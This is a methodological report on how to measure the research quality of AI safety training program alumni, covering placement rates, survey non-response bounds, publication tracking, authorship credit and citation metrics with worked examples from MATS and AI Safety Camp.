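# Measuring the research quality of AI safety training program alumni

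## What job placement counts leave out

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Since about 2018, a number of training programs have tried to supply the field with researchers. Most of these fellowships, camps and courses last less than six months, and the research programs among them typically give each participant a project and an experienced mentor. Programs usually report their results as the share of alumni (everyone who took part in a past cohort) who now work in AI safety. That share doesn't measure how good the alumni's research is. To judge that, an evaluator needs to look at the papers alumni write, their supervisors' opinions, how others use their results, and the judgment of experts who read the work.

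Three programs show the range. MATS, short for Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security, runs a 12-week fellowship in Berkeley and London with mentors from AI companies and research groups, and has 631 alumni. AI Safety Camp is a three-month online program in which participants form teams around projects proposed by a project lead. The AI company Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship, funding and mentoring fellows who work on the company's safety questions and usually aim to produce a paper or other public output. More than 200 people have gone through the fellowship since early 2025.

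A placement count is the number of alumni who have taken a job or funded position in AI safety, usually given as a percentage. MATS reports 75% for people who graduated before 2026. A few months earlier, it reported 80% for people who graduated before 2025. The later cutoff includes newer alumni, who have had less time to find work, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone left the field.

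A placement rate depends heavily on what counts as a placement and which alumni respond. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 responded, a rate of 46%. Of those, 78% said they were working on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. That figure includes 49% who were working or interning somewhere and 29% who were doing research independently, so an evaluator who counts only people with an employer would report 49%. The alumni who didn't respond could change the figure even more. The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 reported alignment work, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. MATS said it was also looking alumni up individually, which removes most of this uncertainty because employment is usually public.

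### Two alumni with the same job

Suppose the lookup of alumni jobs is perfect. Ruth and Declan finish a program in the same month and join the same team as research scientists, with the same pay.

Ruth spends her first year testing a monitor, an AI model that reads another model's code and flags sabotage. She finds that it misses most sabotage in files longer than a few hundred lines, confirms this on four models, and releases her test set. Two other companies run the tests and redesign their monitors. Declan writes three papers in the same year. In each, he reports a striking behavior in one model, based on twenty hand-picked prompts, with nothing to compare it against. A student later reruns the first paper's experiment with five hundred prompts and does not find the effect.

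The placement count for this pair is two out of two, and it would be the same if both had Declan's record.

The count can also err in the other direction. One respondent to the MATS survey was a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics who kept thinking about alignment in spare time. Someone in that position counts as a failure whatever they go on to write, while an alumnus who runs operations at a safety organization counts as a success and may do no research at all. (That may be an excellent outcome. It just isn't evidence about research.)

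Placement is some evidence of ability, since employers interview people and read their work before hiring them. But a stronger résumé or a reference can also get someone a job without improving their research. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the program had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

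Once nearly everyone has a job, placement counts no longer separate one group from another, even when their publication records differ. In the same survey, 18 of the 20 respondents whose latest cohort was 7.1 (90%) worked at an AI safety organization, as did 17 of the 18 from cohort 8.1 (94%). Yet 75% of the 7.1 group reported a publication, against 33% of the 8.1 group. Much of that gap is probably because the later group had only just finished, and MATS warns that the survey over-represents engaged and successful alumni.

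### What research quality means

Research quality is how sound, original and useful a person's research is. MATS lists more than 215 publications and 17,000 citations next to its placement figure, but these totals measure quantity, and a few widely cited papers could account for most of the citations.

Soundness means that the evidence supports the claims. One group of Anthropic Fellows studied an effect they named subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. A reviewer would want to know whether traces of the trait had slipped into the data, and how far the effect extends. The Fellows filtered the data rigorously and the effect persisted. They also found that it occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model. Declan's papers have no equivalent of either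 check.

Work is original if it adds something new to the field, such as a result, a method or a question, and useful if it helps reduce risk from AI. For example, an Anthropic Fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) from only a handful of examples. Anthropic describes that work as a key component of safeguards it later deployed.

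Research often has only one or two of three qualities: soundness, originality and usefulness in reducing risk. A careful replication of a known result can be sound and very useful without being original. A theorem about a kind of AI system that nobody will ever build may be sound and original but reduce no risk. A sloppy experiment sometimes points to a real flaw in a safety measure, which is useful to whoever then does the experiment properly. An evaluator who asks for a single "quality" score will get an average of these qualities with unknown weights, and two raters who disagree may just be weighting them differently.

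### Signals, and how they go wrong

Nobody can observe research quality directly, so evaluators work from signals, which are observable quantities that serve as evidence of it. Forty citations to a paper is a signal, and so is a supervisor's score of 8 out of 10.

Validity is how well a signal reflects the quality it stands for. Votes on a forum post have poor validity as a signal of soundness if readers vote for conclusions they already like. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree. If one expert scores a paper 8 and another scores it 4, a single expert's score is not very reliable.

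A signal can be highly reliable but have almost no validity. Two people who count the words in a paper will agree exactly but learn almost nothing about its quality. Job placement has a milder form of this problem. Two assistants searching public profiles will mostly agree on where alumni work, and their agreement can make placement counts look like stronger evidence of research quality than they are.

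Legible output is work that an outsider can find, date and credit to a person, such as a published paper. An internal memo that persuades a team to drop a flawed experiment isn't legible, even if it was the most valuable thing its writer did that year. Programs differ a lot in how much legible output they should be expected to produce. In AI Safety Camp's 2026 edition, one team intended to produce code and a working paper simulating a market in permits for large AI training runs. Another planned to contact hundreds of people and organizations that campaign against harms from AI and bring them together. A search for papers would find the permit simulation but not the outreach.

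### Three questions that need different evidence

The question of whether alumni research is good is easy to confuse with two others: how much of that quality the program caused, and which participants did best.

A program that admits excellent researchers could have excellent alumni research even if it taught them nothing. To measure the program's effect, an evaluator has to estimate what the same people would have done without it. In a 2024 MATS survey of its alumni, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, but only 8% said that the program had made the publication's quality "much higher". These answers are guesses, and it is generous to count "possibly" as evidence of an effect. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part for no stipend, which suggests that a fair number were determined enough to find another way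 into the field.

Identifying the best participants matters most to employers and to whoever runs admissions. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 offers in the summer 2026 cohort of MATS, which studies alumni outcomes partly to improve that selection. Ranking individuals requires much more precise scores than comparing cohort averages does. If an expert's score for each person has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point on a ten-point scale, averaging over 60 alumni reduces that to 1/√60, or about 0.13 points, which is small enough to tell a cohort that averages 6.5 from one that averages 6.0. But the error in the difference between two people's scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. If Ruth scores 7 and Declan scores 6, and the evaluator knows nothing else about them, the chance that they are in the wrong order is roughly one in four.

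The rest of this report is about the quality of alumni research. It covers causation and ranking only where they affect how to read the evidence.

### The 2026 audit of 17 programs

There is little published evidence on any of these questions. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, a behavioral scientist who leads evaluation at ProVeg International, audited what 17 training programs say about their own results, including MATS, AI Safety Camp and Anthropic Fellows. Thomas-Walters had no stake in any of the programs, and used AI to find and extract their claims before checking every figure against the live page.

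| What the program publishes | Programs, out of 17 |
| --- | --- |
| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method alongside the headline figure | 2 |

The MATS survey shows why response rates matter. Without knowing that 46% responded, readers could not have worked out that the reported 78% might mean anything from 36% to 90%. Fixing outcome measures in advance guards against a program advertising whichever outcome looks best once the cohort is over. If a program tracks six independent outcomes, and each has a one-in-five chance of looking impressive by luck alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%.

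The audit covers only what programs publish, not everything that is known about them. Ryan Kidd, the chief executive and co-founder of MATS, replied that the funder Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed evaluations of MATS and never released them. Only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research carried out that assessment. ML4Good, which runs short training courses and was not among the 17 programs audited, published its own impact assessment in response to the audit. Thomas-Walters welcomed ML4Good's commitments to preregister the next round and to track people who did not attend.

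None of the five checks in the table concerns research quality, and the remedy Thomas-Walters proposed barely does. It would compare applicants who scored just above a program's admission cutoff with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be about equally able, so later differences between them would come mostly from the program. The main outcome would be full-time work in AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision, and the second would be publication. This is a good design for learning whether programs cause placements, but a program could carry it out flawlessly, pass all five checks, and still not know whether it was producing people like Ruth or people like Declan.

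A commenter who had worked with ML4Good raised a problem that affects any kind of average. In a group of fifteen, the commenter said, the top three often have more impact than the other twelve combined, and a comparison at the cutoff leaves them out. This was admittedly a rough estimate, but if it is anywhere near right, a placement count is badly suited to detecting what a program achieves because it gives every alumnus the same weight.

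Kidd made a more basic objection, arguing that most of the value of AI safety work lies in reducing existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Nobody can observe that reduction in the near term, and near-term proxies "might be highly misleading", so a good evaluation would need people with expertise in both AI safety strategy and measurement. He said he would still fund an independent evaluator himself if not for the conflict of interest, and elsewhere in the discussion he suggested expert panel scores of end-of-program work as one possible early proxy.

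Another reply in the discussion noted that people in the field still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers, has been good or bad for safety. Two experts could agree that a paper on the method is sound and original, but disagree completely about whether it made the world safer. Kidd's objection is therefore strongest against measures of usefulness and much weaker against measures of soundness, since a student can find out in an afternoon whether Declan's effect survives five hundred prompts. The objection applies to placement counts at least as strongly as to anything else, because a job is one step further from reduced risk than the research somebody does in it.

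## Listing alumni and their work

Before judging alumni's work, an evaluator has to list the alumni, set the period to cover, search for each person's work, and decide which finds count and how to divide the credit for joint papers. It's best to settle the rules before searching, since an evaluator who already knows that a cohort wrote forty forum posts and two conference papers can no longer decide neutrally whether forum posts count. One reply in the discussion under Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) recommended publicly posting the outcome definitions and analysis plan, with a timestamp, before anyone sees the data. It also suggested that whoever classifies the outcomes shouldn't know who took part in the program. This is only possible if the search also covers people who didn't take part, such as rejected applicants.

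### The list of participants

The list should come from admissions records and include everyone who started, even those who dropped out or never wrote anything. An alumni directory is a poor substitute because the people most likely to be missing are those who lost touch with the program.

Small mistakes about who belongs on the list matter when the counts are small. MATS first reported that 7% of respondents to its 2024 alumni survey were working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). The corrected figure was 1.4%. Of the five people counted in the original figure, two had not completed the program in the period the survey covered, and two more had answered too late to be in the dataset.

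An evaluator also needs a rule for people who attend more than one cohort. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker of alumni papers for cohorts 5.0 to 9.0, and assigns these people to their latest cohort. This avoids counting anyone twice, but it makes the earlier cohort look weaker than it was, because returning participants are presumably among the keener ones. The tracker has 584 entries, but the rows of the cohort table add up to 382. The analysis doesn't explain the gap, though some of it could come from people who have one entry per cohort. An evaluator should want one row per person and a total that matches the admissions records.

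The same person can also be on two programs' lists. One commenter on the AI Safety Camp assessment described doing the camp, then two rounds of MATS, then about a year of independent research. Both programs can fairly list that person's papers, but a funder who added the lists together would count those papers twice.

An evaluator also has to choose which cohorts to cover. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) tracked 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, out of about 249 people across all the camps. Those three camps were old enough for later work to have appeared, and all of them ran online. Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to evaluate together. Holton agreed that this was a concern and gave it as the reason for trusting the tracked camps more. But the results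 probably don't generalize to the earlier, in-person camps.

### The observation window

The observation window is the period after a program during which alumni work counts. It should be the same length for everyone and start from each person's end date. In the MATS tracker, cohort 9.0 had about six months to publish and cohort 6.0 about two years, so MATS warns against comparing their raw rates.

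Suppose two equally good cohorts have 40 members each, and in each cohort one more person publishes for the first time every month. If an evaluator checks one cohort after 6 months and the other after 24, 15% of the first and 60% of the second will have published. Counting only the first 6 months gives 15% for both.

Six months is too short for most purposes, though. In the discussion under Thomas-Walters's audit, Kidd said that MATS's most impactful outputs typically appear 6 to 18 months after the program. A window of 18 or 24 months would catch more of them but would leave nothing to report about recent cohorts. Even two years will miss some work. One respondent to the 2024 survey was back at university, trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project.

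Work that began before the program causes the opposite problem. A participant may arrive with a paper under review that comes out two months after the program ends. The paper is fair evidence of the person's research ability, but not of what they learned in the program. Dating each piece by its first public version helps, and so does keeping the application form, where people usually describe what they are working on. In *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, used application forms to judge that 18 of its 342 participants were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. It later found 123 doing so, an increase of 105. An evaluator can use the forms for papers too, by marking every project the applicant mentioned.

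### Searching for each person's work

For each name, the evaluator searches Google Scholar or another academic index, preprint servers (where researchers post papers before peer review), the forums where much AI safety work first appears, and code repositories. Personal websites and employers' pages often list work that these searches miss. The evaluator saves the link, date and full author list for each item so that somebody else can check the entry later.

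Shared names cause the largest errors, and they distort the total number of papers much more than the share of alumni who have published. Suppose a cohort of 60 people wrote 90 papers in the window, and one of them, Wei Zhang, has the same name as a chemist who published 45. If the search includes the chemist's papers, the total rises to 135 and the average from 1.5 papers per person to 2.25. The share of alumni with at least one publication rises by at most 1 in 60, and not at all if the alum also published something.

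Searches also miss work by people who changed their name, spell it in more than one way, or post under a pseudonym. These omissions won't cancel out the false matches, because wrongly including one prolific author can add more papers than are lost by missing ten pseudonyms. A reasonable rule is to accept a paper only if something besides the name ties it to the person, such as an employer, a coauthor from the same cohort, or a link from the person's own website. A second searcher can then repeat the work for twenty alumni to see how often the two searchers disagree. Better still, the evaluator can send alumni their own lists to correct, which takes each person a few minutes, and keep the search results for anyone who doesn't reply.

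### Surveys and independent tracking

Surveys miss alumni who don't reply. Holton and Yagudin ran a survey alongside their tracking, which allows the two methods to be compared. They invited participants from every camp to take the survey and received 24 responses, about 10%. Four of the 24 (17%) said that the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. For the tracking, they looked up the careers of 101 people, regardless of whether those people had answered a survey, and identified 8 (8%) who had plausibly changed direction after the camp.

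The comparison is imperfect because the survey covered more camps and relied on people's own opinions. Still, Holton and Yagudin thought the tracked figure was more reasonable because surveys tend to attract people with strongly positive or negative views. They also calculated that in the worst case, if the camp had been pivotal for none of the people who didn't respond, the survey's rate would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

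The same reasoning gave the range of 36% to 90% for MATS placements, and it works for any survey. If *r* is the response rate and *p* is the share of respondents who have published, then:

- the lowest possible share among all alumni is *r* × *p*, if no non-respondent has published
- the highest is *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*), if every non-respondent has.

The 2024 MATS survey had a 46% response rate, and 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program. The share among everyone surveyed is therefore at least 0.46 × 0.68, or about 31%, if no nonrespondents had published, and at most 0.31 + 0.54, or about 85%, if all of them had. The gap between the bounds is always 1 − *r*, where *r* is the response rate, so the gap here is 54 percentage points and would be the same for a larger program with the same response rate.

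The truth is unlikely to be near either extreme, but the survey alone can't show where it lies. Later MATS data hint that surveys overstate the share of alumni who have published. In the 2025 survey, all six respondents whose latest cohort was 5.0 reported a publication, whereas the tracker had one for only 14 of the 26 people listed under that cohort. Six people is a tiny sample, and the two sources may define a publication differently. MATS also treated blank answers in the 2025 survey as "no", which pushes the reported share down.

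An evaluator can narrow the bounds by looking up a random sample of the people who didn't respond. Suppose they search for 30 of the non-respondents to the 2024 survey and find that 12 (40%) have published. The estimate for all alumni is then 0.46 × 0.68 + 0.54 × 0.40, or 53%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The search would take an afternoon or two and reduce the range from 31% to 85% down to roughly 45% to 61%.

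ML4Good, which runs eight-day bootcamps, tried to extrapolate its alumni survey results to non-respondents in its 2026 assessment. In the discussion under Thomas-Walters's audit, ML4Good said it had also published its response rate and that it had set its outcome measures before sending out the survey, though not before the cohorts ran. Kidd said in the same discussion that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis.

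Another advantage of tracking is that a skeptic can repeat it, which is useful when the evaluator has ties to the program. Arb's directors, including Yagudin, had been through AI Safety Camp, and the camp's organizers paid $10,000 for the assessment and commented on it before publication. Holton investigated independently. Anyone who doubts the result can look up the same people and count their papers, which isn't possible with 24 private survey answers. Surveys are still better for learning what a search can't show, such as who did which part of a joint paper.

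### What counts as a publication

The tracked AI Safety Camp participants show how much depends on the definition.

| What Holton and Yagudin counted | People, out of 101 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any written work on AI or AI safety, including forum posts | 67 | 66% |
| A publication on AI or AI safety | 48 | 48% |
| A first such publication after the camp, ignoring the camp project and its follow-ups | 21 | 21% |
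| The same, and plausibly a change of career direction, after filtering out people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields | 8 | 8% |

All four figures describe the same people, and a program could honestly advertise any of them if it gave the definition. The last two are meant to identify researchers whom the camp brought into the field, and they suit that purpose. They would be poor measures of research quality, because they would exclude someone who had published before the camp even if that person then wrote the group's best paper. An evaluator interested in quality should keep people with earlier publications and mark which work is new. Leaving out the camp project is more defensible, since later work is better evidence of what people can do without the program's support.

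MATS figures also depend on which outputs are counted. Five months after its spring 2024 extension, a further period of funded research for some participants, MATS reported that 75% had published results in some form, counting papers, forum posts and code. Of those, 57% had work accepted at a conference, or about 43% of all participants. In the 2024 alumni survey, the most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, at 45%. Some forum posts contain careful experiments and others are thoughts written up in an evening, so it would be a mistake to exclude them all or to give each one the same weight as a paper. Recording the type of every item lets the evaluator report results with and without forum posts.

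One piece of research can appear as a forum post, a preprint, a workshop paper and finally a conference paper. These are four versions of one item, and counting them separately would reward people for resubmitting.

None of this measures quality. Holton and Yagudin wrote that they were unable to measure the quality of AI safety research because such work is so difficult to assess, and because it is often unclear whether a piece of work contributes more to safety or to AI capabilities. They used simpler measures that they called flawed, such as the number of publications, and listed the quality of alumni research as a subject for further study. They estimated that the camp spends roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher, and tentatively concluded that producing researchers in this way does slightly more good than funding a typical AI safety project. They added that assessing how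 good those researchers are could change that conclusion.

### Credit for joint papers

Most papers have several authors, so the evaluator needs a rule for assigning credit. Suppose a paper has five authors. The first three, Ilse, Marco and Tova, are alumni, the fourth is an engineer from outside the program, and the last is the mentor. Under full credit, each author gets credit for the whole paper. Under fractional credit, each gets one fifth. Under first-author credit, Ilse gets all of it.

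| Rule | Ilse | Marco | Tova | Sum for the three alumni |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fractional | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| First-author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If each alumnus gets full credit for a coauthored paper, adding up their individual scores counts a paper by three alumni three times. For a cohort total, it's better to count each distinct paper once. Even then, the total doesn't show how much the alumni contributed. MATS, for example, advertises totals of coauthored papers, and a paper on which a participant was the eighth of ten authors would presumably count as much as one that a participant wrote alone.

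The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Marco is a middle author on three more five-author papers, and Ilse has no others. Marco leads by 4 to 1 under full credit and by 0.8 to 0.2 under fractional credit, but Ilse leads by 1 to 0 under first-author credit. If Ilse designed and ran the whole study while Marco fixed bugs in four projects, the first-author rule is the most accurate. But if Marco built the software that all four depended on, that rule gives no credit to a very valuable researcher.

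Under fractional credit, adding a fifth author who only commented on a draft cuts everyone else's share from 0.25 to 0.2, though their work hasn't changed. First-author credit is ambiguous when two people share first place, and it mostly depends on surnames in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where authors often appear in alphabetical order. For individuals in experimental work, the number of first-author papers is probably the best single measure, with full credit reported next to it so that people like Marco are still counted. Where a paper includes a statement of who did what, that should override any formula.

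The evaluator should mark papers that alumni wrote with their mentor, report the count with and without them, and ask the mentor what the alumnus contributed. The mentor may have chosen the question, spotted the flaw in the first experiment and rewritten the introduction, in which case a good paper is as much evidence of the mentor's ability as of the alumnus's. In the 2024 survey, 72% of MATS alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value. Counting only work done after the program doesn't fully remove the mentor's influence, since one respondent had been in "continuous productive research dialogue" with a mentor for almost two years. Work without the mentor is the clearest evidence of what someone can do independently, but dropping every joint paper would penalize alumni whose mentors thought well enough of them to hire them.

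## Counting papers and citations

Once the list of alumni and their papers is in order, the cheapest next step is to count. Evaluators mostly use four measures:

- The paper count is the number of distinct papers in the observation window.
- The citation count is the number of times later works list those papers in their references.
- The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a person's papers have at least *h* citations each.
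- A field- and age-normalized citation rate divides each paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year, then averages the results. For *n* papers with citations *c* and field-year averages *e*, it is (1/*n*) × Σ(*c*/*e*), so a rate of 1 is ordinary.

Suppose an alumna called Hana has written six papers.

| Paper | Field and year | Citations | Average for field and year | Ratio |
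| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Language models, 2023 | 120 | 40 | 3.0 |
| B | Language models, 2024 | 14 | 20 | 0.7 |
| C | AI governance, 2024 | 9 | 3 | 3.0 |
| D | Language models, 2025 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| E | AI governance, 2025 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| F | Language models, 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0.0 |

Her paper count is 6 and her citation count is 149. Her h-index is 4, because her fourth most cited paper has 4 citations and her fifth has 2. The ratios add up to 9.2, so her normalized rate is 9.2/6, or 1.53.

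Paper A has thirteen times as many citations as paper C, but both have three times the average for their field and year. Nearly all of A's citations have no effect on the h-index, which would still be 4 if A had only 4 citations. The normalized rate is fairer across fields but unstable for new papers. Two more citations of paper F would raise Hana's rate from 1.53 to 1.87, so it's sensible to leave out papers less than a year old.

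The rate also depends on how the evaluator assigns papers to fields, which is awkward for AI safety because the work spans machine learning, security, policy and philosophy. If the evaluator classified Hana's two governance papers under language models, her rate would fall from well above average to 0.82, which is below average.

### How one paper moves an average

In a hypothetical cohort of ten people with 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11 and 15 citations, the mean is 5 and the median is 3.5. If the last person's paper gains another 1,000 citations, the mean rises to 105 even though the other nine people have done nothing different, and the median stays at 3.5.

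The citations that MATS advertises are skewed in this way. By September 2026, MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* page listed more than 220 papers, over 19,000 citations and an organizational h-index of 59. If there are exactly 220 papers and 19,000 citations, the mean is about 86 citations per paper. But an h-index of 59 means that at most 59 papers have 60 or more citations, so at least 161 have 59 or fewer, and the median is at most 59. Those 161 papers have at most 9,499 citations in total, so the other 59, about a quarter of the papers, have at least half of the citations.

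Totals like these also grow without any improvement in the research. Around the start of 2026, when it was recruiting for that summer, MATS reported more than 150 papers, 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37. About eight months later, the number of papers had grown by about half and citations had more than doubled. Unless MATS changed how it counts, much of the increase in citations must have come from older papers, since the newest ones had only had a few months to be cited.

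### The MATS cohorts compared

The May 2026 analysis of MATS data has the most detailed publication figures available for any AI safety training program.

| Latest cohort | People | Published at least once | Median papers | Mean citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.0 | 26 | 14 (54%) | 1 | 41.7 |
| 5.1 | 25 | 19 (76%) | 1 | 45.9 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 (62%) | 1 | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 31 (94%) | 3 | 37.8 |
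| 7.0 | 27 | 19 (70%) | 2 | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 37 (80%) | 2 | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 (48%) | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 47 (63%) | 1 | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 12 (14%) | 0 | 2.2 |

The ".1" rows are extensions of the main programs, not separate intakes. MATS uses "5.1", for example, for the four-month extension that followed the main 5.0 program. The table puts people in their latest cohort, so the 6.0 row mainly contains people who stopped after the main program rather than everyone who started in cohort 6.

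The rows for the main program and the extension are hard to compare. To get into the 5.1 extension, participants needed a mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a good research plan, so stronger researchers were more likely to get in. They then had four more months to finish papers, and many said the extension was the only part of MATS in which they produced legible work. The gap between 62% for 6.0 and 94% for 6.1 is some mixture of selection and extra time.

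There is no 9.1 row yet, so the 9.0 row seems to include people who will later move to one. The 8.0 row has only 21 of the 96 people listed under cohort 8, so it would be unfair to judge the cohort by them. Combining each cohort's rows gives a better comparison, assuming that each mean covers everybody in its row.

| Whole cohort | People | Published at least once | Mean citations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
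| 5 | 51 | 65% | 43.8 |
| 6 | 75 | 76% | 35.1 |
| 7 | 73 | 77% | 15.7 |
| 8 | 96 | 59% | 6.7 |
| 9 | 87 | 14% | 2.2 |

These sums are probably close to the real cohort sizes. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, which matches the same publication tracker to graded research plans, has 76, 100 and 87 people for cohorts 7, 8 and 9.

Mean citations are about twenty times lower for the newest MATS cohort than for the oldest, which came about two years earlier, but elapsed time explains this much better than a decline in research quality. Mean citations fall with each successive cohort, while the share of alumni who have published is fairly flat across the three oldest cohorts and drops only for the two newest, which had had the least time. This is what we would expect if most people who are going to publish do so within a year or so, and their papers then collect citations for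 much longer. Mentors' ratings also show no decline. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* reports average ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for cohorts 6 to 9.

To compare cohorts fairly, an evaluator needs to count papers published within a fixed time after the program, and citations received within a fixed time after each paper's publication. Suppose everyone in two equally good cohorts publishes one paper six months after the program. Each paper gets 2 citations in its first six months and 10 more over the next year. If the evaluator checks the older cohort 24 months after its program and the newer one after 12, the older cohort will average 12 citations per paper and the newer one 2. Counting only citations from each paper's first six months gives an average of 2 for both.

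If alumni have 12 months to publish and each paper has 12 months to gather citations, nobody can score a cohort until two years after it ends. Under that rule, only cohorts 5 and 6 were ready, or nearly ready, in May 2026. Readers can't apply these time limits themselves because the table has no publication dates, but whoever holds the tracker could.

### Who made the table, and where it goes wrong

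The overview page of the MATS analysis (2026) is dated May 10 but lists no author, and the pages are on a general web-hosting service instead of MATS's own site. The data are applications, mentor evaluations, alumni publications and a survey, with identifying columns removed. Probably only MATS had all of these. The stated purpose was to help design selection for the autumn 2026 cohort. Notes such as "Saved to project memory" suggest that an AI agent did at least some of the work. The figures are probably genuine, but nobody has publicly vouched for them, so it's best to treat the analysis as an internal working document.

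The text and tables have other inconsistencies besides the mismatch between the tracker's total and the cohort table. Cohort 9.0 has 12 published alumni in one table and 13 in another, and cohort 7.0 has 19 out of 27 in one and 18 out of 26 in the other. The text gives the sample sizes for predicting publication as roughly 50 to 80, but they range from 21 to 87. According to one page, people with missing data were dropped, but according to another, this removed too many people, so the analysis filled the gaps with averages instead.

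None of these errors changes a publication rate by more than about one percentage point. However, the summary of the alumni survey reverses a finding. The table shows that MATS alumni named skill development most often, but the sentence below it places skill development behind both connections and a stronger résumé. It is safer to rely on the tables and ignore the commentary.

The analysis also used application data to predict who would publish. Given one person who had published and one who hadn't, the model picked the one who had about three times in four. That figure is probably too high, because the model was tested on the same people it was trained on. For cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the best predictor was a reviewer's score for the applicant's existing publication record, so a paper count partly measures what people could already do when they applied.

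### What citations measure

The average number of citations per paper in a field depends on how many references each paper has and how fast the field is growing. A larger field produces more citations, but they are spread over more papers, so size alone does not raise the average. Suppose every paper cites 20 papers from its own field, all from the previous year. If the field publishes the same number of papers every year, the average paper receives 20 citations. If the field grows by a fraction *g* each year, the average is 20 × (1 + *g*).

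Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London, measured growth on arXiv, the preprint server where much machine learning research first appears (Contaldi, 2026). Between January 2022 and November 2025, papers in its AI category grew by about 47% a year and mathematics papers outside computer science by about 7%. In the simplified model, these growth rates would give the average AI paper 29 citations and the average mathematics paper 21, with no difference in quality. Citation counts will therefore make an alumnus who proves theorems about agents look worse than one who tests chatbots.

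*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the average reference section in a computer science paper grew from 682 words in 2015 to 1,261 in 2025. Longer reference lists create more citations overall, so a raw citation count from 2025 is worth less than the same count from 2015.

Normalizing by field and year removes most of these differences, but not the effect of fashion within a field. Someone who writes an early paper on a topic that later becomes popular will get a citation from nearly everyone who works on it afterward. One paper is rarely enough to tell whether this reflects good research taste or luck.

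It also does not remove the effect of well-known coauthors. One paper that MATS features, on language models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear, has 19 authors, including several established researchers. MATS lists one of the 19 separately, apparently as its fellow. Nobody knows how many citations the paper would have had if the fellow had published it alone.

A critical citation adds as much to a paper's citation count as a favorable one. Suppose Declan's first paper, the one whose effect vanished with five hundred prompts, now has 40 citations. An evaluator picks 20 of them at random and reads the sentences around them. Eleven mention the paper in passing, three use its method, and six report that the effect doesn't hold up. That suggests that about 12 of the 40 citations are evidence against the paper. Reading 20 passages takes about an hour, so it's practical for the few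 papers that account for most of a cohort's citations, but not for every paper.

Forum posts, which many alumni write, are the largest gap for AI safety in particular. Citation databases mainly cover academic papers, and a link from one post to another usually adds nothing to anyone's count. If a post later becomes a paper, the count may miss people who cited the original. An alumnus whose posts changed how dozens of people design experiments could have a citation count of zero. (Use that leaves no reference at all, such as a company adopting a test, needs a different kind of search.)

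Some papers, which bibliometricians call sleeping beauties, also go unnoticed for years before other researchers see their value. These papers will have few citations after two years, but waiting ten years to count would produce results too late to be useful for running a program. A reasonable compromise is to publish the two-year figures and repeat the count for the same papers at five years. If the ranking of alumni changes a lot, the two-year counts weren't very informative.

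### Citations and reviewers' opinions

If citations tracked quality, papers that expert reviewers liked should be cited more. The best test in machine learning comes from NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

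In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) looked up citations seven years after the conference for all the accepted papers and for the 680 rejected papers (out of 1,264) that they found had appeared elsewhere. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few very highly cited papers wouldn't dominate the result.

| What reviewers scored | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
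| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Likely impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |

Cortes and Lawrence found essentially no correlation between accepted papers' quality scores and their later citations. One rejected paper ended up with more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations. Cortes and Lawrence speculate that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and attracts more citations, in which case citation counts partly reflect clarity.

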